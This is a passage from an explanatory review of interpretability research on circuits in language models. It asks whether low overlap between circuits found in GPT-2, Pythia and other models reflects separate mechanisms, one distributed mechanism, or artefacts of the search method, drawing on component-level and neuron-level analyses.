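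If a signal can take either of two routes, some circuits will keep one route and some the other, so neither will appear in every circuit. A core can therefore be missing from the edges that all circuits share. The 20 circuits for choosing names may have a larger core of this kind. Testing the edges that appear in most of them would be a fairer check than looking only at the 11 edges that appear in all of them.

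Bayat Makou and colleagues compared the computations more directly by replacing the full model's internal state at the end of one prompt with its state from a prompt in another band. In the four larger models, the output followed the new state at least 94% of the time, almost exactly as often as when both prompts came from the same band. The models evidently represent the answer the same way for rare and common words.

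They also checked that their method can detect separate mechanisms. They trained small transformers to either copy a word from the prompt or recall one from a memorised table, depending on the prompt's first token. In six of these models, ablations confirmed that copying relied on attention heads and recall on MLPs. Circuits for the two rules shared 21% of their combined edges, compared with 79% for circuits from repeated searches on the same rule. The edges specific to one rule did not help with the other.

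These results do not contradict the 4.1% overlap in GPT-2, because that search penalised reusing edges to find how far circuits can differ, whereas the search in Pythia was free to return to the same edges. Copying rare words also requires the same rule as copying common ones, so the two tasks were unlikely to reveal different mechanisms. Bayat Makou and colleagues acknowledge that the models might still contain several independent pathways, and that testing this would require ablating multiple circuits.

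### Counting by components or by neurons

The number of mechanisms also appears to depend on the size of the parts researchers examine. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) extracted a separate circuit for each of 1,000 examples of six tasks, including addition, choosing names and answering science questions. They did this in five language models, once with whole attention heads and MLPs as the units and once with single MLP neurons.

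| Measure | Whole heads and MLPs | Single neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Share of an example's circuit that recurs in at least half of the task's examples | 89% | 4% |
| Extra accuracy lost by removing a task's own circuit instead of another task's | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |

When circuits are made of whole components, a model seems to use nearly the same circuit for every example of a task, but also for unrelated tasks. Circuits made of individual neurons are specific to a task, but few neurons recur from one example to the next. A second search method gave similar results. The pattern arises partly because MLPs are large, each containing thousands of neurons that can do different things. In one Llama model, the circuits for all six tasks shared 17 components, 14 of them MLPs.

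Counting either kind of unit would therefore give a misleading number of mechanisms. Counting components could suggest that addition and science questions share one mechanism, while counting neurons could suggest that each addition problem has its own. Removing the neuron circuit for choosing names, unlike the others, did not lower accuracy. That task may depend mainly on attention heads, as the circuit from Wang and colleagues suggests, or other neurons could do the same work.

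In circuits made of whole components, the search method affected which components were included more than the task did. Circuits that two methods found for the same task shared only 23% of their combined components, while circuits that one method found for two different tasks shared 56%. Little overlap between two circuits is therefore weak evidence that a model has two mechanisms.

### Many mechanisms, many slices or many artefacts?

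The low overlap between circuits in GPT-2 has three possible interpretations, which predict different results in further experiments.

If the model has *many separate mechanisms* for a behaviour, removing one should leave another working. Backup heads come closest to this, though they are not independent of the heads they replace. Circuits A and B do not pass this test, because removing either one makes the model fail. Separate mechanisms could also be complementary rather than redundant, like the heads that add up evidence for a fact.

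If the model has *one distributed mechanism*, each circuit is a part of it, as the random groups of neurons were in the wide image classifiers that Doimo and colleagues studied. The shared components in GPT-2 and the common core in Pythia fit this interpretation best. However, the mechanism in GPT-2 cannot be spread evenly over its edges, because removing two or three edges can make the model fail.

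If the circuits are *artefacts of the search*, they get the right answers in ways that the full model does not. The three-edge circuit is probably an example, and Drori found others in weight-sparse models. More such circuits can pass a lenient test. Using another search method, Chen and colleagues found that the least similar pair of circuits shared 6.4% of their combined edges when circuits only had to favour the right name over the wrong one, and 34% when they had to match the model's probabilities for every possible next word.

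More than one interpretation may be right, since a search could find real slices of a mechanism and also add edges that work only in isolation. Testing the circuits on new sentences could help to separate the interpretations. In "Mary and John went to the shop. Mary was thirsty, so John gave a drink to", both names appear twice, so a circuit that only counts names has no basis for choosing "Mary". Circuits that are slices of one mechanism should make the same choices as the full model on such sentences, including the same mistakes, while artefacts should often disagree with the model and with each other. Even if the circuits agreed, researchers would still need to remove the unshared edges of A and B, first separately and then together, to test whether the slices are redundant.
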